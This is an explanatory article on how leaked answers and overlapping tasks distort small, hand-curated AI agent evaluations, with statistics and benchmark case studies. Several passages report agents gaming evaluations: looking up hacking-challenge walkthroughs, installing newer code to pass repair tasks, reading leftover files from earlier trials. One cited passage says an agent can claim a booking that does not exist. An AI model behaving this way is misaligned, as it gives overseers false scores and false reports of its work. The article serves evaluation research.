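# Contamination and topic coverage in hand-curated evaluations of AI agents

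## Why overlapping tasks and leaked answers matter in a small evaluation

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a company database, and chooses each step based on what the last one returned. An agent evaluation is a set of tasks that measures what an agent can do. Each task has an instruction, a setting to work in and a way to score the result. Many of these sets are hand-curated, meaning that people choose, write or check the tasks one by one. Hand-curated sets are small, often 80 to 500 tasks.

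The main result is usually a single pass rate, and two faults can distort it without being visible in the number. Tasks may overlap, so the set measures one skill several times and another not at all. An answer may also leak, so an agent passes without the skill the task was meant to test.

### What one task costs

Suppose an airline wants to test an agent for its help desk. One task might be "Move Ms Okafor's Rome flight from Tuesday to Thursday, if her fare allows changes." The agent gets a copy of the booking database, the fare rules and a tool for changing reservations. To pass, it has to find the booking, check the fare rule, look for a seat on Thursday and make the change. A grader, in this case a short program, then checks the database. It ignores the agent's closing message because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, an agent can say it has booked a flight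 when no reservation exists. The guide calls each attempt at a task a trial. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and runs it as an agent, and a score always reflects both the model and the harness.

Even for this small task, someone has to build the mock airline and make it reset completely between trials. Anthropic found that Claude scored higher than it should have on some internal tasks because it had read files left over from earlier attempts. Someone also has to write a reference solution to prove that the task is solvable, and experts have to agree on what counts as a pass. Skipping these checks can also make scores too low. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, but scored 95% after Anthropic's staff repaired faulty grading and loosened the harness.

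Specialised evaluation sets stay small because they take so much money or expert labour to build. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the examples of CUAD, a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated 2 million dollars, and FrontierMath, whose roughly 300 problems took more than 60 mathematicians. For *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 20 experts wrote 138 tasks with their scoring scripts, and a panel of four reviewed every task, sending it back for revision if any member objected. Agent evaluations are also expensive to run. AgencyBench's tasks come in linked chains called scenarios, and one scenario takes an agent about 90 tool calls and a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

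A small set of tasks can be useful early in development. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, because early changes to an agent have effects large enough to see in a sample that size. A small set becomes a problem when people use it to rank agents that perform similarly.

### Leaks from outside and overlap within

Training contamination means that a model's training data included test tasks or their solutions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers guidance from nine countries and the European Union. It warns that systems trained on a benchmark's contents, or just on its format, may score higher than they would on unseen data, and it recommends keeping questions or answers private.

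Search-time contamination happens when an agent finds the question or its answer on the web during the test. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, use a somewhat wider term, solution contamination, for any access to information that improperly reveals the solution. They used an AI tool to search stored transcripts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where they work. Some agents had looked up walkthroughs for hacking challenges. Others, asked to repair a piece of software, had looked up or installed a more recent version of the code. At least 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, contained a success that came from such a leak, as did at least 0.1% of those from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. These are lower bounds, but effects of that size would be too small to distinguish from ordinary error in an evaluation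 of a few hundred tasks. Web research tasks are more exposed because evaluators cannot switch off the internet when they are testing an agent's ability to search it.

Even if no answers leak, a set with overlapping tasks provides less independent evidence about the agent than its length suggests. Leaks inflate the score. Suppose an agent can really do half of a set of 100 tasks. If the answers to five of the others leak, it scores 55% instead of 50%, and a set twice as long with the same share of leaks would have the same five-point error. Overlap mostly makes the score less precise, which adding tasks does fix, as long as the new tasks are distinct. The two faults can also compound. Near-duplicates are tasks so similar that solving one nearly guarantees solving the other, so a leaked answer to either gives away both.

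In a small evaluation, leaked answers, a cluster of similar tasks and plain luck can all affect the results in much the same way, so it can be hard to tell which is responsible. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, keeps about 85% of its roughly 230 tasks private (METR, 2026). In March 2026 it recomputed its results without the public ones. For most models, this changed the 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time, by 5 to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from just under 12 hours to a little over 7. Training contamination could explain such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Nearly all of the gap came from a handful of AI research problems that involve optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how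 much a few tasks can change a result.

### Three senses of "distinct"

Makers of evaluations often promise distinct or diverse tasks, and the words can mean at least three things.

In one invented task, a traveller wants to cancel a hotel room in Lisbon and get the money back, and in another, a patient wants to cancel a physiotherapy appointment and recover the deposit. Any list of topics would separate the two, under travel and health care, but the procedure is the same: find the record, read the cancellation policy, compare today's date with the deadline, cancel, and refund. If the two companies' tools had the same names, the tasks would have the same tool sequence (the ordered list of tools in the reference solution). An agent that tends to skip the policy will probably fail both tasks.

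The third sense is redundancy in the information tasks provide about which agent is better, where results on some tasks predict results on others. If every agent either passes both cancellation tasks or fails both, the second task adds nothing to the ranking. Tasks that share a subject and procedure are not always redundant in this sense. If the clinic's policy contained a badly worded exception that made half the agents fail, the second task would separate agents that the first left tied. Conversely, a task with a new subject and procedure adds nothing to the ranking if every agent passes it.

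An evaluation's maker can check the tasks' subjects and procedures before running any agent, but can detect redundancy only from the results of many agents on the same tasks.

None of the three replaces the others, because people want different things from a score. Someone choosing between two products cares about information. Someone asking whether an agent is ready for a job cares about coverage, which is the share of the relevant topics, procedures or languages that the tasks reach. An easy task in a neglected area still adds to coverage. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its method, estimated that measuring the length of task at which agents succeed 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of task lengths. A less varied set could miss the sort of task that an agent fails in real use.

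### How overlap widens the error

The usual way to put an error on a score treats the tasks as a random sample from a large pool of tasks that someone might have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the method for language models. If an agent passes a fraction $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the standard error of the pass rate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is roughly how far the score tends to fall from the pass rate on the whole pool. At a pass rate of 50%, it is 5.6 percentage points with 80 tasks and 2.2 points with 500. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on each side.

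*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Almost everyone who reads a leaderboard wants to know the second, and overlapping tasks make that estimate less precise. For someone who cares only about the tasks in the benchmark, overlap doesn't reduce precision, because the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty.

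The formula also assumes independence, which related tasks break. Suppose the tasks come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have correlation $r$. Each result has variance $p(1-p)$. The variance of a group's total has one such term for each of its $m$ tasks, plus $m(m-1)$ terms for the ordered pairs, each of size $r\,p(1-p)$. Adding up the $n/m$ groups and dividing by $n^2$, to turn the total into an average, gives

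$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)r\bigr]$$

The bracket is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work of 1965 on surveys that sample people in clusters. Dividing the number of tasks by it gives the effective number of tasks, that is, how many independent tasks would be equally precise:

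$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

If $r$ is 0, nothing is lost. If $r$ is 1, every group counts as a single task.

Questions in real evaluations can be strongly correlated. Miller computed clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the data instead of assuming it, for three existing question sets. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered error was about three times the naive one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a within-group correlation of about 0.28 and makes the 2,500 questions equivalent to around 700 independent ones. Variants made from a single template can be much more strongly correlated. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying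 rule and a within-rule correlation near 0.9, so its effective number of questions is about 130. Accounting for this widens the 95% interval from 1.2 points on each side to 7.5, and the apparent ranking of three leading models no longer holds. Even weak correlation matters when groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 reduce the effective number to 29% of the nominal one.

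The effective number is an approximation, and it depends on the question as well as the dataset. In an experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. When evaluating agents, the effective number for one agent's pass rate depends on how correlated its results are across tasks, but for the gap between two agents it depends on how correlated the differences in their results are.

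Small sets also make standard confidence intervals too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of evaluations with known true pass rates and found that, with 100 independent questions, a nominal 95% interval from the standard formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. In the extreme case, an agent that passes all of 20 tasks gets a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its pass rate is known exactly. For ungrouped tasks, they recommend the Wilson interval, an older method that works well near 0% and 100%, or a simple Bayesian one. For grouped tasks, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow when data were scarce, and only a Bayesian model of the groups was reliable at every size they tried. Miller's formulas suit sets with many groups, but a typical hand-curated agent set is closer to the cases that Bowyer and colleagues simulated.

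### AgencyBench: 138 tasks, 32 scenarios

Li and colleagues arranged their 138 tasks in 32 scenarios of one to five tasks, about 4.3 on average. In one scenario, the agent builds the board game Gomoku for a web browser, and each of five tasks adds features to what the agent made before. Mistakes in the first task can make the other four fail, so results within a scenario are almost certainly correlated. The strength of that correlation is unknown, so the table shows results for several possible values, assuming scenarios of equal size.

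| Assumed correlation within a scenario | Effective number of tasks | Standard error at a 50% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 138 | 4.3 points |
| 0.2 | 83 | 5.5 points |
| 0.5 | 52 | 6.9 points |
| 0.9 | 35 | 8.5 points |
| 1 | 32 | 8.8 points |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, chosen because it lies between the figures for MGSM's translations and the maintenance questions. At that correlation, the 138 tasks give about as much information as 52 independent ones. This estimate treats the groups as equal in size, but only 18 of the 32 scenarios have the full five tasks. Accounting for the unequal sizes would lower the estimate slightly, to between 47 and 50.

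This affects how small a gap between models the set can detect. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, detecting a true gap of 3 points four times out of five takes 969 independent questions. On the same assumptions, 138 independent tasks could detect a gap of about 8 points, and 52 could detect one of about 13. GPT-5.2 leads AgencyBench with an average score of 56.5%, 8.8 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 in second place. The set could detect that gap if its tasks were independent, but not if the differences between models had a correlation of 0.5 within groups of related tasks. The next two models are within 1.3 points of Opus, which is too close for the set to rank the three reliably at any reasonable correlation.

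Li and colleagues seem to accept this point implicitly. Every pass rate they published is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that they counted scenarios rather than tasks. With one round of feedback, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4.6 all scored 28.1%, or 9 of 32 scenarios, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

The mix of topics also affects the ranking. Of the 138 tasks, 50 cover game development, 15 cover back-end programming, and 10 cover the use of tools through a common connection standard (MCP). Weighting the six areas equally, rather than by number of tasks, moves Grok 4.1 Fast from fifth place to third. Neither weighting is the correct one, but the order below first place depends on which is used, and the overall score doesn't show this.

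### When related tasks are worth having

Li and colleagues deliberately linked their tasks to see whether an agent can keep track of a job as it grows over hours, which 138 unrelated tasks could not have shown.

Overlapping tasks can also test consistency. A help desk agent might handle a refund correctly on Monday and botch the same refund on Tuesday, and only repeated or reworded versions of one task will reveal this. Anthropic recommends measuring consistency as the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three in a row only about 42% of the time. Repeats do not replace new tasks, though. In Miller's example, extra attempts at the same questions can remove at most two-thirds of the variance in the score, and the rest comes from which questions are in the set.

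Some pairs of tasks are useful because they are nearly alike. To test whether Claude searches the web at the right moments, Anthropic needed questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that do not, such as who founded Apple. An agent that always searches would look perfect if it were tested only on the first kind. Translations are useful for a similar reason. Using the same problem in ten languages largely removes the effect of its difficulty from a comparison between languages, although the ten versions provide much less evidence about mathematical ability than ten different problems would.

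An evaluation with related tasks needs to account for their overlap when it reports results. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. METR's tasks fall into about 80 families of up to 20 similar tasks, and it weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. It calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole families first, then tasks within them, then attempts. The resulting intervals often extend to a factor of two in either direction.

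## MyPCBench, HumanAgencyBench and AgentMercury: finding near-duplicate tasks

METR can give less weight to tasks from the same family only because someone has grouped them. People can group a small set of tasks by reading them. For larger sets, they often use software that compares the wording. Software is far faster, but it can miss differently worded tasks that need the same work and flag tasks that only sound alike.

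### Checking by hand: MyPCBench

*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang et al., 2026) tests agents as personal assistants. The agent works on a simulated Linux desktop belonging to Michael Scott, the manager in the sitcom *The Office*. The desktop has 17 imitations of real web apps, including a bank, an airline and a food-delivery service, which hold thousands of his emails, payments and bookings. In one task, Michael asks the agent to check that his colleague Pam is among his contacts and then send her $100.

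MyPCBench started from 2,749 requests from the online community around OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent. It dropped any request that nearly duplicated one already kept, that no simulated computer could support (such as "call my mom"), or that needed an app other than the 17 available. This left 184 tasks, about one for every 15 requests. That ratio doesn't show how repetitive the requests were, because some were dropped for being unsupported or needing other apps.

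Coding agents wrote the first drafts of the tasks, the scoring criteria and the 17 apps, and people selected and checked them. At least two authors reviewed each task, and reviewers ran every task from start to finish. They confirmed that every person and item it named existed on the desktop, that the agent could find the answer there, that a screenshot was enough to judge each scoring criterion, and that the task was not a near-duplicate of another in the set.

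All 184 tasks passed this second round. The first round may have caught every near-duplicate, or reviewers may have missed some, since someone reading one task will notice its double only if they remember the other. The review page grouped tasks by their main app. This puts many likely duplicates next to each other, but it would separate two tasks with the same steps in different apps, such as cancelling a flight and cancelling a holiday rental.

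A human check has the advantage that people can judge the work a task requires. Another MyPCBench task asks how much Michael sends each month through Zelle, the payment service he uses to pay Pam, and who receives it. Both tasks involve the same app and the same unusual word, but a reader can see immediately that they are different, because paying Pam takes a single transfer and the other task requires a ranked spreadsheet of two months' payments.

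The difficulty is the number of comparisons. A set of $n$ tasks contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ten times as many tasks means about a hundred times as many pairs. If comparing two tasks takes 30 seconds, the work grows like this:

| Tasks | Pairs | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 41 |
| 184 | 16,836 | 140 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,163 |

The last row amounts to about two years of full-time work. Sorting 1,000 tasks by subject into 20 equal groups and comparing only within groups would leave 24,500 pairs. But this would skip every pair of tasks from different subjects, such as the hotel and physiotherapy cancellations in the earlier example.

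### Turning wording into a similarity score

The oldest of the common automatic methods, TF-IDF, counts words and gives rare ones more weight. In its simplest form, the weight of word $t$ in task $d$ is

$$w_{t,d} = f_{t,d}\,\ln\frac{N}{n_t}$$

where $f_{t,d}$ is how often the word occurs in the task, $N$ is the number of tasks in the set, and $n_t$ is the number of tasks that contain the word. A word that appears in every task gets a weight of zero. Each task becomes a list of weights, one for every word in the set's vocabulary. The cosine similarity of tasks $a$ and $b$ is then

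$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_t w_{t,a}\,w_{t,b}}{\sqrt{\sum_t w_{t,a}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t w_{t,b}^2}}$$

It is 0 if the tasks have no weighted words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

Suppose a set of 100 tasks includes "Cancel the hotel room in Lisbon and get the money back" and "Cancel the physiotherapy appointment and recover the deposit". The comparison ignores small words such as "the" and "get". If "cancel" appears in ten of the tasks, its weight is $\ln 10$, or 2.3. If each of the other words appears in two tasks, their weights are $\ln 50$, or 3.9. The two tasks share only the word "cancel", so their similarity is 0.07, although they need the same procedure. The first task and a copy of it with Lisbon changed to Porto have a similarity of 0.81, and they are near-duplicates. But a high score doesn't guarantee that two tasks are near-duplicates. Changing "refundable"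 to "non-refundable" in a long instruction would barely affect the score, yet it could reverse the correct action.

Paraphrases are the main weakness of word counts. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which describes a system for writing questions used to grade reports, gives the example of asking for the Statue of Liberty's height and asking how tall it is. Sentence embeddings are meant to handle such cases. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The same cosine formula then compares the lists. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compared embeddings with several measures of word overlap on reworded versions of questions from three benchmarks. In most cases, embeddings were better at separating the reworded duplicates from other pairs.

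Embeddings only partly solve the problem. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), software that sorted purchases into categories was much more accurate on descriptions it had already seen than on new ones. Switching from TF-IDF to embeddings narrowed one such gap from 23.8 points to 19.1. An embedding model's training also affects which texts it treats as similar. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that a model trained to match paraphrases may not place a question near its correct answer. Embedding models also cut off text beyond a maximum length, which could matter for long agent instructions. Neither TF-IDF nor embeddings take account of the database the agent will work in unless someone adds a description of it to the text.

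### HumanAgencyBench: low average similarity

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures six chatbot behaviours that help people stay in control, such as asking a clarifying question when a request leaves out something essential. Its tests are single messages to a chatbot, so they are simpler than agent tasks, but its checks for variety would work on any set of written tasks.

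For each behaviour, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate tests and then scored their quality. The authors kept the best 2,000, converted them to embeddings and used the k-means algorithm to sort them into 500 clusters. K-means assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The authors then kept the most central test from each cluster, which probably removed many near-duplicates because similar tests tend to fall in the same cluster.

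They then measured the variety of the 500 tests that remained. They calculated the TF-IDF similarity of every pair, and they used k-means again to divide the tests into 20 topic clusters. To summarise how evenly the tests were spread, they used entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{20} p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of tests in cluster $k$. If every cluster holds 5% of the tests, $H$ reaches its maximum of $\ln 20$, or 3.00. If they are all in one cluster, it is 0. Raising $e$ to the power $H$ gives an effective number of clusters, meaning how many equally full clusters would have the same entropy. For example, if one cluster held half the tests and the other 19 shared the rest equally, the entropy would be 2.17 and the effective number about 9.

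| Behaviour (500 tests each) | Mean similarity | 95th percentile of similarity | Entropy | Effective number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | 0.020 | 0.076 | 2.94 | 18.9 |
| Avoid value manipulation | 0.030 | 0.082 | 2.94 | 18.9 |
| Correct misinformation | 0.022 | 0.062 | 2.88 | 17.8 |
| Defer important decisions | 0.048 | 0.093 | 2.93 | 18.7 |
| Encourage learning | 0.026 | 0.072 | 2.88 | 17.8 |
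| Maintain social boundaries | 0.040 | 0.107 | 2.92 | 18.5 |

Sturgeon and colleagues found no exact duplicates and conclude that the tests are highly diverse. Their figures show that most pairs of tests share little vocabulary and that no single cluster dominates, but the figures are a poor way to detect near-duplicates.

Suppose a set contains 250 different tests, each included twice with one name changed. Half of the 500 tests are redundant, but only 250 of the 124,750 pairs, or 0.2%, are near-duplicates. Even if each of those pairs had a similarity of almost 1, they would raise the mean similarity by only about 0.002. The 95th percentile would hardly change, because more than 6,000 pairs lie above it. Both versions of a test would normally land in the same cluster, so each cluster's share of the tests would stay the same, and so would the entropy. A search for exact duplicates would find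 none, because the two versions of each test differ by a name.

An effective number of 19 clusters shows that the tests are spread evenly over the 20 clusters, but not that the clusters cover 19 different topics. K-means returns 20 clusters because it was set to return 20. Given 500 requests to cancel a hotel room, it would still return 20 clusters, perhaps divided by city, and the entropy could still be close to 3.

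TF-IDF can also miss shared templates. GPT-4.1's instructions for the first behaviour included an outline to follow: a problem, when it started, what the user has tried, and a request for advice. The published examples include a traveller looking for local food, an employee with a 90-minute commute and a householder with a leak. Each mentions a failed attempt to solve the problem and then asks what to do. TF-IDF gives little weight to the wording these tests share because it appears throughout the set, so the similarity score depends mostly on the words for food, commuting and plumbing. Some common structure is deliberate here, because all 500 tests are meant to measure one behaviour. In a set meant to cover many skills, the same scores could hide a serious lack of variety.

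### AgentMercury: a low average with many near-twins

Each task's similarity to its nearest neighbour, the most similar other task in the set, is more useful for finding near-duplicates. In *AGENTMERCURY*, Jeong and Yoon (2026) calculated both this and the mean for 43,300 tasks, which they generated for training agents rather than evaluating them. Each task takes place in one of 4,326 simulated companies, which have their own databases and tools for jobs such as managing customers or sending email.

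The median TF-IDF similarity between a task and its nearest neighbour was 0.83, and 8.3% of tasks had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.99. The mean similarity between tasks was 0.13, which on its own would suggest a varied collection.

Only 17% of the pairs above 0.99 came from the same company. The paper estimates that this share would have been about 78% if the cause had been generating ten tasks for each company. The other 83% matched tasks from different companies, which suggests that the generator was reusing templates. Adding more companies would therefore not necessarily have made the instructions more varied.

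Two of these tasks can have nearly identical wording without being duplicates, because the same instruction might need different tools, or lead to a different answer, in another company's database. Grouping the tasks by wording did little to separate them by kind of work, and customer management made up between 53% and 61% of every group. Grouping them by available tools produced clear groups for customer management, billing, project management and support. The paper concludes that distance between texts was a poor measure of task diversity in its collection. The 8.3% is best read as the share of tasks that need further checking.

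Sets written by people can also contain close neighbours. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) found that in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, nearest-neighbour similarity was 0.985 at the 95th percentile. About one question in 20 had a neighbour at least that similar, because overlapping subjects contained nearly identical questions.

### What threshold makes two tasks one?

Counting distinct tasks automatically requires choosing how similar two tasks must be to count as the same. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice matters. They started with 10,240 mathematics and coding tasks, which were training tasks like those in AgentMercury. They then varied the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) below which they treated two tasks as duplicates.

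| Distance threshold | Equivalent similarity | Tasks remaining out of 10,240 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 9,820 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 9,310 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 8,460 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 7,210 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 5,380 |

The same collection therefore contains 9,820 or 5,380 distinct tasks, depending on the threshold. The counts fall steadily, with no sudden drop to mark a natural boundary between duplicates and distinct tasks.

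The choice of threshold made little difference to the paper's own question, which was how quickly an agent improves as the number of training tasks grows. The exponent that describes this stayed between 0.245 and 0.272 at every threshold. The choice matters more for someone making an evaluation. A threshold that is too strict about what counts as a duplicate leaves repeated tasks in the score, while one that is too loose throws away tasks that experts may have spent days writing.

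He and colleagues also compared their rule with human judgement. Three volunteers judged whether the tasks in each of 500 pairs required materially different skills or ways of using tools. The embedding rule, at its usual distance of 0.15, agreed with the majority on 80.4% of pairs, a modest improvement on the 68.0% that would come from calling every pair different. They reported that it wrongly treated different tasks as the same at a rate of 11.2%. A rule that ignored the wording and compared the types of tools and inputs in the reference solutions did better, agreeing with the majority on 87.2% of pairs.

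The human-validated collection had 6,540 tasks, while the embedding rule left 8,460. A distance threshold somewhere between 0.20 and 0.30 would have brought the total close to the human one. But it could have merged the wrong tasks, so matching the human count is not enough to justify a threshold.

A project also cannot safely borrow another's similarity threshold. *ContextBench* (2026), an evaluation of how coding agents find relevant code, removed tasks with an embedding similarity above 0.90, which cut its pool by around 20%, from about 3,900 tasks to 3,100. He and colleagues lost 9% at the same threshold. The two teams had different tasks, and the same score can mean different things under different embedding models.

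### Using software to choose what to read

The exact similarity threshold matters less if it only selects pairs for a second check. DoGMaTiQ uses embeddings to find pairs of questions with a similarity above 0.9, then uses a language model to judge whether the two questions mean the same thing. Running the model on every pair would be too expensive, but with this filter, a duplicate pair with a similarity of 0.8 would not reach the model.

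*PROBE* (2026), a study of the software bugs that coding agents find, describes a more cautious filter. It passes a pair of bug reports to a language model if any of six similarity measures is high enough, and the cut-off for embeddings is only 0.57. The researchers set the cut-offs so that the filter kept all 217 duplicates that the model had confirmed among 3,770 pairs. On a separate group of pairs, it kept 472 of 474. Because the model makes the final decision, a loose filter leads to extra model calls but doesn't merge different bugs by itself.

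The type of filter still limits what the second step can find. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) used a similar method to look for leaks between 1,535 training tasks and 12 groups of benchmark tasks. It selected 190 pairs by overlap in wording, reviewed their meaning, and found no contamination. But a benchmark task rewritten in new words might never have reached the review. One way to test a filter is to plant duplicates and see whether it finds them. Agents-as-Peers planted five exact copies in each of its comparisons. Planting paraphrases, or tasks with a new story and the same steps, would be a harder test.

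Even when every pair of tasks is judged correctly, the set may not divide into separate groups. Suppose one task is to cancel a flight, a second is to cancel a flight and a hotel room, and a third is to cancel the hotel room. A reviewer might reasonably match the second task with each of the others, but the first and third have less in common. Merging all matched tasks would reduce the three to one. PROBE scored individual pairs instead of groups for this reason. Duplication can also run in one direction, since an agent that completes the second task can probably do the first, but the reverse is less certain.

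For a hand-curated set, a person can replace the language model in the second step. MyPCBench's 184 tasks form 16,836 pairs, but pairing each task with only its nearest neighbour leaves at most 184 pairs to read, which would take about an hour and a half at 30 seconds each. Reading three neighbours per task would take less than five hours. Choosing neighbours only by wording will miss some tasks that have different stories but need the same steps, so it would be worth also reading a second list of pairs based on the reference solutions.

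## DeepResearch Bench and WideSearch: spreading 100 or 200 research tasks over topics

A search for near-duplicates can find repeated tasks, but not topics that have no tasks. To avoid such gaps, makers of evaluations often list the topics they want to cover and set a quota, or number of tasks, for each in advance. Among web research benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench distributes its tasks in proportion to how often people ask about each topic, while WideSearch aims to spread them evenly.

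### From 96,147 user queries to 100 tasks

A deep research agent takes an open question, searches the web many times and writes a long report with citations. To decide what to ask such agents in *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with 96,147 queries that people had typed into a chatbot with web search. They removed user IDs and other personal details, then had the language model DeepSeek-V3 select the queries that needed several rounds of searching, some analysis and a full report. This left 44,019 queries (46%), which the same model sorted into 22 topics, such as transportation, travel and history. The topics came from WebOrganizer, a list of categories designed for sorting the web pages that language models train on.

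The team then divided 100 tasks, 50 in Chinese and 50 in English, among the topics in proportion to this distribution, so a topic with 10% of the queries gets ten tasks. Each task represents about 440 queries. The team kept the set small because running and grading research agents is expensive.

The queries determined only how many tasks each topic got. People with a PhD or more than five years' experience in a field wrote the tasks, aiming to test the upper limit of what agents can do. The team screened each submission for quality, clarity, complexity and fit with its definition of deep research. If 8% of the queries were about travel, eight tasks would be too, but they might be very different from what users had asked about travel. The benchmark therefore reflects which topics users ask about more closely than what kinds of question they ask.

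Every quota also depends on DeepSeek-V3's labels, and Du and colleagues do not report comparing those labels with human ones. If the model often labeled travel questions as transportation, the quotas for both topics would be wrong, and having experts write and screen the tasks would not correct them.

A second language model, the judge, grades the agents. It writes criteria for each task, then uses them to score the agent's report alongside a reference report. If the agent's report earns $a$ points and the reference earns $b$, the agent's score is

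$$S=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

A score of 50% means that a report is as good as the reference report. The reference reports came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research in April 2025. The same product led the first results with 48.9%, followed by OpenAI's Deep Research with 47.0%.

In April 2026, the *DeepResearch Bench* project page put Xiaoyi DeepResearch first with 57.00%, or about a third more points than the reference reports, and Cellcog Max second with 56.67%. Both scores came from Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, which Google was about to retire. In May, the maintainers announced there that GPT-5.5 would replace it and that they would maintain only the new judge's leaderboard from June. Scores from the two judges can't be compared directly, so the 57.00% is not a baseline for newer agents.

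Two other benchmarks have similar names. *DeepResearch Bench II* is a successor with 132 tasks that replaces the reference reports with 9,430 yes-or-no criteria taken from articles by experts. When it came out in January 2026, the strongest systems met fewer than half of the criteria. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse and colleagues, 2025), with a space between "Deep" and "Research", is an unrelated benchmark from the company FutureSearch.

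### Are Chinese transportation tasks harder?

DeepResearch Bench has 100 tasks across 22 topics and two languages, an average of 2.3 tasks for each of the 44 combinations. A topic with 2% of the queries would have only one task in each language.

Du and colleagues found that all 16 systems they tested scored below their own averages on the Chinese transportation tasks, and concluded that these tasks were more difficult. This would be strong evidence if the systems' scores were independent. If each system also had an even chance of scoring below its average, the probability of all 16 doing so would be 1 in 65,536.

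But the systems weren't independent, because they all answered the same few tasks. A single awkward question could pull all of them down. To see how much this matters, write the gap between system $i$'s score in a cell and its overall average as

$$g_i=d+e_i$$

Here $d$ is the part that all systems share, because the cell's tasks happen to be hard or easy for everyone, and $e_i$ is the part specific to system $i$. Suppose that no topic is really harder than another, and that $d$ and the 16 values of $e_i$ are independent draws from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. All 16 systems fall below their averages when every $e_i$ is smaller than $-d$. By symmetry, $-d$ is one more draw from that distribution, so this happens when $-d$ is the largest of 17 draws, which has probability 1/17.

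Across 44 cells, chance alone would then produce about 2.6 in which every system scored below its average. Du and colleagues point out one such cell. The estimate assumes that half of the variation in scores is common to all systems. It would be lower if they had less in common and higher if they had more, which is plausible because four of the 16 systems are versions of Perplexity's Sonar.

The scoring formula could also explain this result. Because $b$ is in the denominator, an unusually good reference report lowers every agent's score on that task, even if the question is no harder than others. In a cell with two tasks, one such report could be enough to explain the result.

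Du and colleagues' claim is only about this particular set of questions, and it may well be right. It doesn't show that agents are worse at researching transportation in Chinese. Testing that would take many more tasks. Going from two tasks to 20 would cut the sampling error to about a third.

### WideSearch: six principles and five stages

WideSearch tests agents on research that is tedious rather than intellectually difficult. One of its tasks asks for every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, name, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows, and an agent succeeds only if its whole table is right.

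In *WideSearch*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) set six principles for the benchmark. Each task should require a large amount of information about many separate items. Its answer should not vary with time or place, and graders should be able to check it against fixed facts. The information should be public, but there should be too much of it for a model to answer from memory. The sixth principle, that tasks should come from a variety of industries, is the only one about the set as a whole.

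Some of these principles limit what the benchmark can cover. Wong and colleagues introduce this kind of research with a job seeker who wants every vacancy that fits certain criteria. Vacancies change daily, so that request would break their rule about stable answers.

They built the tasks in five stages:

1. Annotators selected promising questions from real user queries and rewrote them to remove ambiguity.
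2. An annotator searched the web for the full answer to each question, and recorded the time taken, the searches made and the number of pages read.
3. Several strong language models tried the question without any tools. If one of them answered it completely, the team discarded it.
4. The team also discarded any question that had taken the annotator less than 10 minutes or fewer than 10 web pages.
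5. A commercial agent attempted each remaining question, and both the scoring software and human experts graded its answer. Where the two grades were less than 95% similar, the team revised the task and tried again.

Most of the final tasks are far above the minimum difficulty. People working through 100 of them averaged 2.33 hours and 44 web pages per task.

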